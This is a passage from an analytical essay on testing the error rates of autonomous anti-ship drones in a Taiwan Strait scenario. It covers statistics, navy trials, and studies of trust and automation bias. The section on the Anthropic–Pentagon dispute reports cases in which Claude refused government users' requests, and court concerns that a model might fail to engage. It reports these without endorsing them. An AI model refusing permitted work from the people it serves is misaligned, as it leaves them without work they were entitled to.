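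The drones could still use movement as a second check. If they attacked only ships that both matched the target profile and moved suspiciously, and if the two kinds of error were independent, f would fall from 2% to about 0.1%, or about one civilian ship attacked in the whole strait. But Reifschneider's limits are designed to catch fast boats near a port, and a slow landing ship might never exceed them. A navy would have to set its own limits using data on local traffic and Chinese landing exercises. War would also change how civilian ships move, since ferries fleeing missile fire will not keep to their timetables.

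### Two anti-ship missiles

A radar-guided missile can hit a civilian boat even when no enemy is using deception. On 1 July 2016, the crew of the Taiwanese patrol ship Chin Chiang accidentally launched a Hsiung Feng III anti-ship missile during an exercise at the Zuoying naval base in Kaohsiung. The missile flew about 75 kilometres in two minutes and hit a Taiwanese fishing boat near the Penghu islands. The warhead did not explode, but the missile killed the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injured his three crew members. A court later sentenced three navy members to between 14 months and two years in prison, and a higher court shortened one of the sentences.

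The Hsiung Feng III uses radar to home in on ships, so it may have found the fishing boat by itself. The accident does not show how often such missiles confuse civilian boats with warships, because nobody had meant to launch this one or given it a suitable target area. But a carefully written order does not protect anyone from a weapon launched by mistake, so commanders who keep large numbers of drones ready to search for ships also need to prevent accidental launches.

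Designers built the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile to search for ships far beyond the horizon. If such a missile flies 400 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour towards a ship moving at 20 knots, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,080 square kilometres by the time the missile arrives. With one merchant ship per 100 square kilometres, the circle would also contain about 11 merchant ships. A missile that attacked one of the 12 ships at random would hit the intended one about 8% of the time.

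The U.S. Navy withdrew the missile in 1994 and converted it into a version for attacking targets on land, according to Seaforces Online's *rgm-109 tomahawk ugm tlam*, which gives no reason. The navy may have feared hitting neutral ships. It may also have had less use for the missile after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and the threat from its fleet receded. There is no evidence for either explanation, so the withdrawal does not show that the navy thought the missile was bad at telling ships apart. There is also no combat record to show how well it could do so.

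## What testing can and cannot show about error rates

To justify sending drones across the whole strait, a navy would have to show that they mistake no more than about 0.42% of civilian ships for enemies, the limit worked out earlier for drones that recognise 90% of enemy ships. It could test this by removing the warheads, sending the drones among many civilian ships and counting the mistakes. A long run without mistakes is good evidence of a low error rate, but a drone with a higher rate could also produce one by chance.

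### How many encounters a claim needs

If a drone has a probability f of attacking each civilian ship it encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance that it attacks none of n ships is (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is 1%, the chance that it attacks none of 100 ships is about 37%, so a clean record over 100 encounters is weak evidence that f is below 1%.

Testers commonly ask how high f could be before a clean record became a one-in-twenty event. This value is the 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives, when n is large,

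upper bound ≈ 3/n

where the 3 is the negative of the natural logarithm of 0.05. After 100 clean encounters, the bound is 3%. Getting it down to 0.42% takes about 720 encounters without a single mistake.

One mistake changes the 3 to about 4.7, and two change it to 6.3. A drone that makes one mistake in 720 encounters has an observed error rate of 0.14%, but its upper bound is 0.66%, so it fails. To pass, it would need to reach about 1,140 encounters in total without making another mistake. The table gives the numbers for the three situations considered earlier.

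| Situation | Highest acceptable f | Encounters needed with no mistakes | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the invasion fleet | 40% | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Whole strait, during an invasion | 0.42% | 720 | 1,140 | 1,510 |
| Waters around a blockaded Taiwan | 0.037% | 8,200 | 12,900 | 17,100 |

A navy could test the drones for the box in an afternoon, while the blockade would take a major programme.

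A good drone can also fail this test. A drone with a true f of 0.1%, a quarter of the limit for the strait, has only about a 49% chance of completing 720 encounters without a mistake. A longer test that allows a few mistakes fails fewer good drones. If the navy runs 1,860 encounters and allows three mistakes, the same drone passes 88% of the time, and a drone right at the limit still passes only 5% of the time.

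The navy has to choose the length of the test beforehand. If it keeps adding encounters until the record looks good enough, bad drones will pass more often than one time in twenty. The same thing happens if a manufacturer submits version after version. Out of twenty versions whose error rates are exactly at the limit, one will pass on average, and the manufacturer will want to sell that one.

Testers also need to measure the hit rate, h, at the same software setting, because a drone that never attacked anything would have a perfect record with civilian ships. The acceptable f is also proportional to h, so if the drones recognised only 45% of enemy ships instead of 90%, the limit for the strait would be 0.21% and the clean test would take 1,440 encounters. Measuring h takes fewer trials but is harder to arrange, because the navy cannot use Chinese landing ships in its tests. It would have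 to use recordings, similar ships from friendly countries or mock-ups, and the result would depend on how closely these resembled the real fleet.

### Many pictures of one ferry

The 3/n rule assumes that encounters are independent. If a drone films one ferry for a minute and classifies it correctly in all 720 frames, the navy has learned almost nothing about other ferries.

Suppose testers film 36 ships 20 times each, which also makes 720 pictures. A standard correction for repeated measurements estimates how many independent encounters these are worth:

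effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of pictures, m is the number of pictures per ship, and ρ is the correlation between errors on pictures of the same ship. If ρ is 0, a mistake on one picture of a ship does not make a mistake on another more likely. If ρ is 1, the software gets either all the pictures of a ship right or all of them wrong.

| ρ | Effective number of encounters | Upper bound on f after a clean record |
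|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 248 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 69 | 4% |
| 1 | 36 | 8% |

The formula is only approximate when errors are rare. It also needs a value for ρ, which testers cannot estimate from a record without errors, so they have to assume one or, more safely, test on more ships. In an earlier example, the drones misidentified 19 of 960 civilian ships, an error rate of 2%, and all 19 were ferries of one design. If testers picked 36 ships at random from that traffic, they would have nearly an even chance of missing those ferries entirely, and the drones would then pass with a perfect record. A random sample of 720 ships would almost certainly include several of the ferries.

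Filming the same ferry again is still somewhat useful if the weather, angle and distance are different, but its hull and any resemblance to a landing ship stay the same.

An average over all traffic can also leave the most dangerous errors almost untested. If 20 of the 960 civilian ships are ferries with 300 people aboard, a random sample of 720 encounters includes only about 15 with ferries. If the drones make no mistakes, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.42% for civilian ships in general but 18% for ferries alone. Testers should seek out extra ferries and report the ferry results separately. Showing that the drones meet the 0.42% limit for ferries would take 720 ferry encounters, and these would probably involve far fewer than 720 different ferries.

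### When conditions change

The bound also applies only to encounters like those in the test. Suppose the drones misclassify 0.1% of civilian ships in clear weather and 4% in fog. If the navy tests them only in clear weather, it may well see no errors in 720 encounters, which gives a bound of 0.42%. If one wartime encounter in ten takes place in fog, the overall rate is 0.49%, which is over the limit. If the invasion fleet waits for a foggy day, the rate is 4%.

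A weapon's error rate can change when conditions at sea differ from those in its tests. This is distribution shift, the same problem as with the satellite-image classifiers. More testing in the same conditions does not help. Ten thousand encounters in clear weather would give a very precise estimate of the error rate in clear weather, but not of the rate in other conditions.

*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies on trust in autonomous weapons, concludes that nobody can fully assure these weapons' reliability in operation. It cites unexpected situations and unpredictable interactions between a weapon's parts, and describes AI systems as "brittle" when a task differs even slightly from the one their designers intended. The review contains no test data, so it supports caution but does not show how much performance would fall in any particular case.

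An enemy causes a worse problem than fog, because an enemy looks for the conditions in which the drones fail. Suppose one arrangement of containers in a thousand makes a cargo ship look like a landing ship to the software. In random traffic this barely affects the error rate. But if China discovers the arrangement, it can use it on many cargo ships so that its opponent wastes drones on them. Testing on a random sample of traffic therefore cannot give an upper bound on the error rate an enemy can cause.

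Attempts to deceive recognition software provide some evidence about its error rate. In the tests of disguised drone boats described earlier, printed patterns never made the software label a hostile boat as civilian in 420 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the upper bound on the patterns' success rate would be about 0.7%. That bound would apply only to those patterns and that software, and a cleverer attacker might succeed on the first attempt.

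### New software and confident software

Updating the drones' software makes the old test results doubtful. Retraining a program to stop it mistaking one type of ferry for a landing ship may change how it classifies every other ship, including some it used to get right. Directive 3000.09 requires a new review after a substantial change to the algorithms, but a navy whose enemy changes disguises every week will want to update its drones just as often.

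Replaying old recordings is a quick way to check a new version of the software. If the new version still classes all 720 civilian ships correctly, the same bound on the error rate applies as for the previous version, provided that the engineers did not use those recordings to build or adjust it. If they did, it may be correct only because it was fitted to those recordings. The navy therefore needs a set of recordings that the engineers never see, and it has to replace them from time to time, because the engineers can infer something about the recordings even from a pass or fail result.

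A commander might get around these problems by ordering the drones to attack only ships with a confidence score of, say, 99% for "landing ship". This works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that 99 out of 100 ships with that score really are landing ships.

Scores that are calibrated in a test can be badly wrong at sea if the mix of ships is different, even if the software scores every image as before. Suppose engineers check the scores on recordings in which half the ships are enemies and half are civilian, and find that 99% of ships scoring 99% are enemies. An enemy ship is therefore 99 times as likely as a civilian one to get that score. In the strait there are 24 civilian ships for every enemy ship, so only about 80% of the ships with that score are enemies. Around a blockaded Taiwan the figure is 67%, and in the box it is 99.7%.

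Engineers can correct for this if they know the mix of traffic. The commander's 90% threshold for the strait then becomes a score of about 99.5% on the scale used in the test. Checking the software at that score takes a lot of data. If testers collected 200 ships with that score and all were enemies, up to 1.5% of such ships could still be civilian, three times the share the score implies.

Unfamiliar ships are harder to correct for because the satellite-image classifiers were often at least as confident about them as about familiar types. If the software has no better category for a hospital ship, it might therefore classify it as a landing ship with very high confidence.

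### An adequate body of evidence

No single trial deals with all these problems, so a navy would need several kinds of evidence, starting with the cheapest and safest.

A test must begin with an exact claim. "The drones are 98% accurate" is too vague to test. A testable claim might be that a given version of the software misclassifies fewer than 0.42% of civilian ships between 5 and 40 kilometres off Taiwan's west coast, by day or night, in waves up to two metres. It should also name the types of ship included and the lowest acceptable hit rate. Conditions outside the claim, such as fog or a port, need separate tests.

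Recordings of real traffic come next. Radar stations, patrol aircraft and unarmed drones can record thousands of ships in the Taiwan Strait during peacetime, and port records or a patrol boat can confirm what each one was. The sample should match the actual mix of traffic but include extra ferries, rescue vessels and other rare types whose loss would be especially bad. It should also include boats that switch their AIS off.

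A team that works for neither the manufacturer nor the officers who want the weapon should then try to deceive the drones. The team should know the target profile, because an enemy may learn it from a recovered drone, as Ukrainian investigators did after the Zaporizhzhia strike. It might have a month, a few fishing boats, and a budget for paint, radar reflectors and false radio signals. Its report should describe how much effort each successful trick took, since a disguise that needs only a tarpaulin is more worrying than one that needs a shipyard.

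After that, the drones can fly over the strait without warheads and record which ships they would have attacked. Unlike replayed recordings, these flights test the whole system, including navigation, timing and the rules for breaking off. They are probably the best source of the 720 encounters, as long as the navy counts each ship only once and spreads the flights over several seasons. Their weakness is that peacetime traffic doesn't include ships fleeing missile fire or ferries sailing with the landing ships. Naval exercises with hired ships could imitate some of this.

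Limited use in war comes next, perhaps in the box for one hour, with a second drone filming the attacks. This may expose faults that no exercise would, but it produces evidence about error rates slowly. With ten civilian ships in the box, five operations provide only 50 encounters, and drones with an f of 2% would have a 36% chance of making no mistakes in that many. Reaching 720 encounters would take 72 operations. A few successes in the box therefore don't justify releasing the drones into the whole strait.

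Last, the navy has to monitor the drones and decide beforehand what would end their authority to attack. The right rule depends on what share of mistakes investigators can find. Suppose a new disguise has pushed f up to 1%, and the drones meet each of the strait's 960 civilian ships once. They would attack nearly ten on average. A rule suspending the drones after four confirmed attacks on civilian ships would almost certainly stop them if investigators found every wreck. If investigators found only one in four, the rule would have a 22% chance of stopping them.

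Suspending them after the first confirmed misattack raises that chance to 91%, but it would also ground drones with an f of 0.1% about one time in five. This rule is clearly better for civilians, but a commander who expects another landing the next day may not follow it unless someone else can enforce it. The navy should also suspend authority after a software update, the capture of a drone or an obvious change in enemy tactics, without waiting for a misattack.

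### What the U.S. Navy has tested

Publicly known trials of American naval drones are at a much earlier stage. In July 2025, during a navy test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Two competing companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

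The account comes from a Reuters investigation carried by TRT World. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside suppliers' autonomy software. The Pentagon then indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of those suppliers. L3Harris defended the safety of its product, and the Pentagon described its tests as "competitive and iterative".

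Neither accident involved recognising a target, so they can't be used to estimate f. But they show why testing the recognition software alone is not enough. A boat that accelerates without an order might also leave its permitted area or run past its time limit, and those limits protect civilians when recognition is poor. The failures also seem to have occurred at the interface between different companies' software, where each company could have missed the fault when testing in its own laboratory.

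Testing is still worthwhile when it leads to accidents, because it is much better for a drone boat to hit another drone boat off California than a ferry off Taiwan. The worry is that the navy may not run enough trials after fixing the faults to learn how often they still happen. At the time, BlackSea was already building dozens of boats a month, and the navy had committed at least $160 million to the company.

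The Atlantic exercise in autumn 2025 in which drones sank a retired frigate, the former USS Simpson, looks more like a success. According to Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026), aerial drones and drone boats launched from a single warship, the USS Cooperstown, carried out the strikes, while command centres on shore coordinated them. The article calls the Simpson the first ship that an autonomous swarm has sunk.

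This is evidence that a group of small drones can sink a large warship, at least one with no crew to shoot back or repair the damage. It provides almost no evidence about whether drones can tell enemy ships from civilian ones. Everyone knew where the Simpson was and that it was the target, and navies normally keep other vessels well away from such exercises. If the drones met no civilian ships, n is zero and the exercise sets no upper bound on f. Command centres on shore were also involved, which suggests that communications were working, whereas the drones in the strait would face jamming.

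During the exercise, portable data centres also processed images of more than 20 classes of ship, which the navy can use to train targeting software faster. Small Wars Journal reports no error rates. Images used for training cannot also serve as an independent test, so the navy would have to keep some of the ships out of the training set.

While these programmes were growing, the Pentagon shrank the office best placed to check them, that of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 to oversee the armed forces' tests of new weapons and report on them independently. On 28 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He wrote in his memorandum that a review had found redundant work, and estimated that the cuts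 would save more than $300 million a year.

The armed forces still run their own drone tests after the cuts, but a service that has asked for money to buy a weapon has a reason to want it to pass. An outside office can ask how many different ships the testers used or whether anyone tried to fool the software, but 46 people covering every major American weapon have little time to do so.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

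In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American supplier, went to court after disagreeing over whether AI was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic makes Claude, a general-purpose language model that U.S. defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

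Anthropic's argument about weapons was largely about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not reliably carry out autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that Anthropic based the limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

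Hegseth and Anthropic disagreed over who should decide how the military could use Claude. On 24 February he told the company that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Three days later he accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. The Pentagon had not announced a plan to let Claude choose targets. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that month that it did not want AI weapons that operate "without human involvement".

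The two sides also worried about different errors. Anthropic feared that Claude would make a grave mistake if it acted alone, which for a weapon includes attacking the wrong target. The Pentagon feared that a system relying on Claude might refuse to act. In the terms used for the drones, Anthropic worried mainly about f and the Pentagon mainly about h, and evidence about one would not have resolved the concern about the other.

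On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, though another court reached a different result under a different law. Lin's order describes how the Pentagon tests Anthropic's model, Claude. Before a new version goes into use, the department and outside cloud companies test it on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model, and cannot alter or shut down a version once the Pentagon has it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

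On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could build its restrictions into Claude through training, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports. The court relied instead on the company's control over training and possible updates, and on cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests, though Anthropic had since resolved those cases. Judge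 Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

The designation was still in force in late November. It lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but does not bar other agencies from using the model (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels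 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Neither ruling decided how reliably Claude could choose targets, and neither side has published trials from which anyone could calculate an error rate. A language model is very different from the small recognition program a cheap drone would carry. Still, a navy buying such drones could face the same disagreement with their manufacturer.

The manufacturer knows how it trained the software and has probably seen it fail in ways that no short test would reveal, but it may know little about ferries in the Taiwan Strait, and it has a reputation to protect. The navy knows the strait and will be held responsible for the attacks, but it may be desperate for weapons. Either could be wrong about f, so an independent team should measure it and share the results with both. The government should decide how many mistaken attacks to accept, since that depends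 on the values of C and V.

Testers should treat a supplier's warning about a fault as a reason to test for it. Suppliers who expect to lose their contracts for giving such warnings may keep quiet, and testers will then have to find the faults themselves. The Pentagon's concern is also legitimate, because a commander needs to know before launch whether the software will refuse to attack. Manufacturers should therefore disclose any built-in restrictions, and testers should count unexpected refusals as well as mistaken attacks.

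## Whether commanders and the public match their trust to the evidence

A test result protects civilian ships only if it changes the commander's orders. If f is 2%, for example, the commander should keep the drones inside the box. Researchers have used wargames, surveys and identification tasks to test whether people respond to such evidence.

### A wargame in the Taiwan Strait

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, describe a wargame that poses a problem fairly similar to the commander's. In the latest version, 214 players with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds formed 48 teams. Each team played senior American officials advising the president during a crisis set in 2026.

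In the scenario, boats of China's maritime militia are crowding an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait, and have fired light weapons at a helicopter. The American ships have a new AI defence system that tells friend from foe and can fire by itself or wait for a person's approval. The organisers told every team that the system had passed all its tests and was 25% to 30% more effective in combat when it fired by itself. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American personnel, protect the ships and avoid escalation. The teams chose which rules for opening fire to recommend from seven options, ranging from holding fire no matter what to letting the AI select targets and shoot.

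Some teams heard that the system assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time, and others heard 95–99%. The organisers also varied the crew's training, which was either basic, with much of it on computers, or thorough and under realistic stress. Neither difference had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended.

The result for accuracy is surprising because the more accurate system would make only 3 to 15 errors in 300 encounters, while the less accurate one would make 45 to 90. But the result does not prove that the players ignored the evidence. There were only about 24 teams for each accuracy figure, so the game could reliably detect only large differences. If half the teams in one group chose an option, about 86% of the other group would have to choose it for the game to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

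The players may also have reasonably decided that neither system was good enough to fire by itself. Killing militia members during a standoff could start a war, and even a system that errs once in a hundred encounters would fall far short of the standard in the earlier blockade example. The briefing also did not separate false attacks from missed threats, so players could not work out the danger to fishermen.

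In the second half of the game, the president used the system regardless of what the team had advised. After three days and hundreds of incidents, one of the destroyers the system controlled opened fire on militia boats and caused heavy casualties. Some teams then learned that China was moving to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan, while others learned that China had condemned the attack but withdrawn its boats. This difference did affect how the teams responded.

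Teams that had chosen aggressive actions in the first half did so again in the second 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that had chosen de-escalatory ones. However, Lamparth and colleagues count even gathering foreign intelligence and increasing arms production as aggressive. The list of responses did not include switching the system off, although teams could write that into their plans. The game is therefore weak evidence of whether leaders would withdraw a weapon's authority after a mistaken attack, which they must be willing to do if authority is to depend on performance.

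The researchers also had three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, play the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. For GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9. The stated accuracy had no detectable effect on the models either. Describing all the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths also made no detectable difference, so the models were poor substitutes for people. All three are now old, and the results may not apply to newer models.

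### What makes officers trust a weapon

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, found that trust depended more clearly on accuracy. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the American military draws its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI system that the army was using in a large war against an equally strong enemy, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 5. Lushenko varied nine features at random, including the system's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral.

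| Change in the description | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| Partial human control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| Strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Fewest civilian deaths to most | −0.31 |
| Medium to high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| No regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |

Lushenko explains in his summary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, that maximum precision implies a low false-positive rate. Increasing precision from moderate to maximum raised trust by a little under half a point on the original five-point scale. The number of civilian deaths mattered almost three times as much. This makes sense, because the death toll depends on how much civilian traffic a weapon meets as well as on its precision.

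Some officers may still underestimate the effect of traffic. One wrote of strike systems without an accountable human, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy." Suppose the drones correctly classify 95% of both enemy and civilian ships. In the box, they would attack 38 enemy ships and on average half a civilian ship. Across the whole strait, they would attack the same 38 enemy ships and 48 civilian ones, so an officer who applied the 95% standard there too would accept an order under which most attacks were on civilian ships.

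Trust averaged 0.59, slightly above neutral, even for fully autonomous systems. It fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. Adoption by China or Russia made no significant difference to trust, which is evidence against the idea that officers trust these systems more when rivals have them.

Lushenko defines trust as the expectation that a system will perform reliably. He did not ask the officers whether they would support using it, so his survey does not measure what they would order. An officer might trust a drone to find landing ships but oppose launching it for legal reasons, or distrust it but launch it because the invasion fleet is an hour from the beach. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI but had to accept that it was a big part of the future.

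The trust results also warrant caution. Only about 100 officers took part, and according to the Modern War Institute article, they were a convenience sample that does not represent the American military as a whole. Lushenko's later paper applies the results to AI that advises leaders on strategy, but the scenario described only a new military technology in use during a war. This makes the results more relevant to the commander in the strait, because the officers were probably thinking about something closer to a weapon than to an adviser.

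In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets training to become officers at American universities. They trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate ones, especially if these contributed a lot to the mission. If the difference is generational, tolerance for errors may increase as these cadets replace their seniors, but they may grow more cautious if it comes from inexperience. A single survey of each group is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

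### When people accept a machine's mistake

An operator who must approve each attack needs to know when to reject the software's classification. An operator with automation bias will approve the software's mistakes, as soldiers did when they believed the Patriot system's false missile warning. People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, by ignoring a machine that is right.

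*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were all aged 25 or under and had some university education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, and they could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

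The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did the same, estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

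The second row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. If an operator in the strait approved 8% of the software's mistakes, the drones would attack one or two civilian ships, compared with 19 if the software decided alone. At 18%, they would attack three or four. Either rate would be a large improvement if it held in war.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. But the 44% and 45% probably overstate algorithm aversion. The 236 cadets played five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes about 519 rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the results. Both percentages therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Someone who was already right and kept the same answer would then count as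 having rejected good advice.

The cadets also responded to evidence about their adviser, changing their answers 8.5% of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when testing was described as still under way. The public changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' result is encouraging if operators are meant to take account of test results, although in the experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

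The researchers suggest that West Point's military and AI training may explain the cadets' better results, but they cannot show that it does. The cadets also identified 77% of aircraft correctly during practice, compared with 52% for the public, who were doing little better than guessing and so had good reason to take advice. The groups' results still differed after the researchers allowed for practice scores, but the groups may differ in other ways, and the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

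Approving drone attacks could produce more automation bias than this task did. The participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while an operator asked to approve an attack sees the software's answer first. Operators would also handle many requests in a row, most of them probably correct if the drones are good. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A navy could ask operators to classify the ship before showing them the software's answer, but this takes time, which they may not have if the link is jammed.

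### What the public would choose

Public opinion may limit what governments allow autonomous weapons to do. Opponents of these weapons often cite polls showing that most people oppose them.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's *Algorithmic Aversion?* tested how firm that opposition is. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults about a fictional United Nations mission against insurgents in Nigeria. The commander planned to attack a suspected training camp in a village with either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Each group received different information about how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents. The control group heard only that such mistakes were possible, and 7% of its members chose the autonomous drone. The other percentages are estimates from the study's odds ratios.

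| Information about the risk of misidentification | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No comparison | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Slightly lower for the autonomous drone | about 61% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | about 66% |

A small advantage in accuracy changed most people's choice, and a larger one made no significant further difference. About a third preferred the human pilot even when the pilot made many more mistakes.

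No group was told that the autonomous drone made more mistakes, so the experiment does not directly show how people would react to that. The control group's answers give some indication, because people seem to assume the autonomous drone makes more mistakes without being told. In a separate survey, 300 Americans who received no figures estimated the risk at about 55% on average for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. People who thought the autonomous drone was riskier were less likely to choose it.

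Telling people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths had no detectable effect. People who worried more about human dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many seemed willing to set that worry aside once they heard it made fewer mistakes. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a remote-controlled drone and by an autonomous one. Most, but not all, of the public's opposition therefore seems likely to weaken if autonomous weapons are shown to be more accurate than people.

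Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann later ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which makes the first study somewhat more relevant to an invasion. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

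In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The fully autonomous system had the least support in every country.

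The survey did not mention error rates, so respondents had to rely on their own assumptions. People who thought AI benefited society were much more supportive of its military uses, as were those with more hawkish views. Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country must not fall behind. Without evidence about whether a drone can tell a ferry from a landing ship, people seem to judge the weapon by their opinion of AI or of military force.

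### A chatbot's error about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces reportedly prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of a chatbot's mistake. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* retells the story from CNN, which relied on four unnamed sources.

An intelligence analyst had asked the chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The analyst missed the error, used AI again to format the findings as a standard report and sent it to superiors. Commanders treated the report as accurate. Aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and stopped the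 operation.

One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war" (Ruberry, 2026, *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*). That may be an exaggeration, since a boarding need not lead to fighting, and outsiders cannot easily check the sources' account of how close the forces came.

No autonomous weapon was involved, and people made every decision. The analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, the commanders began the operation and other officials stopped it. The case shows how human review can both fail and work. The commanders apparently did not know that the central claim came from a chatbot, so they could not adjust their trust to the evidence about it. The surveys leave out this problem.

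The officials had time to find the error because boarding a ship takes preparation, but a drone that classifies a ferry as a landing ship may hit it within minutes. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when selecting targets. If a commander relies on AI to decide where to draw the box or whether the ferries have left, a similar mistake could put civilian ships in danger before any drone takes off.

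### From hypothetical answers to decisions in war

Accuracy strongly affected the American public's choices in Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's experiment and the officers' trust in Lushenko's, but had no detectable effect in the wargame. The small number of teams may explain this, and the way they received the information is another likely reason. The public compared two drones that differed mainly in their error rates, so the rates were hard to overlook. The wargame teams read the accuracy figure in a long briefing about diplomacy, available forces and the president's priorities, and then had to agree among themselves. A real commander's situation would be more like the teams', so the surveys may overestimate how much a test result would affect an order.

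The surveys also offered choices that a commander might not have. A remote-controlled drone was always available in the Nigerian scenario, but in a strait where signals are jammed, the alternative to an autonomous drone may be to let the landing ships through. People who prefer a human pilot by a wide margin might still accept the autonomous drone if that were the choice. Their preference for a human pilot is therefore weak evidence of what the public in Taiwan would tolerate during an invasion.

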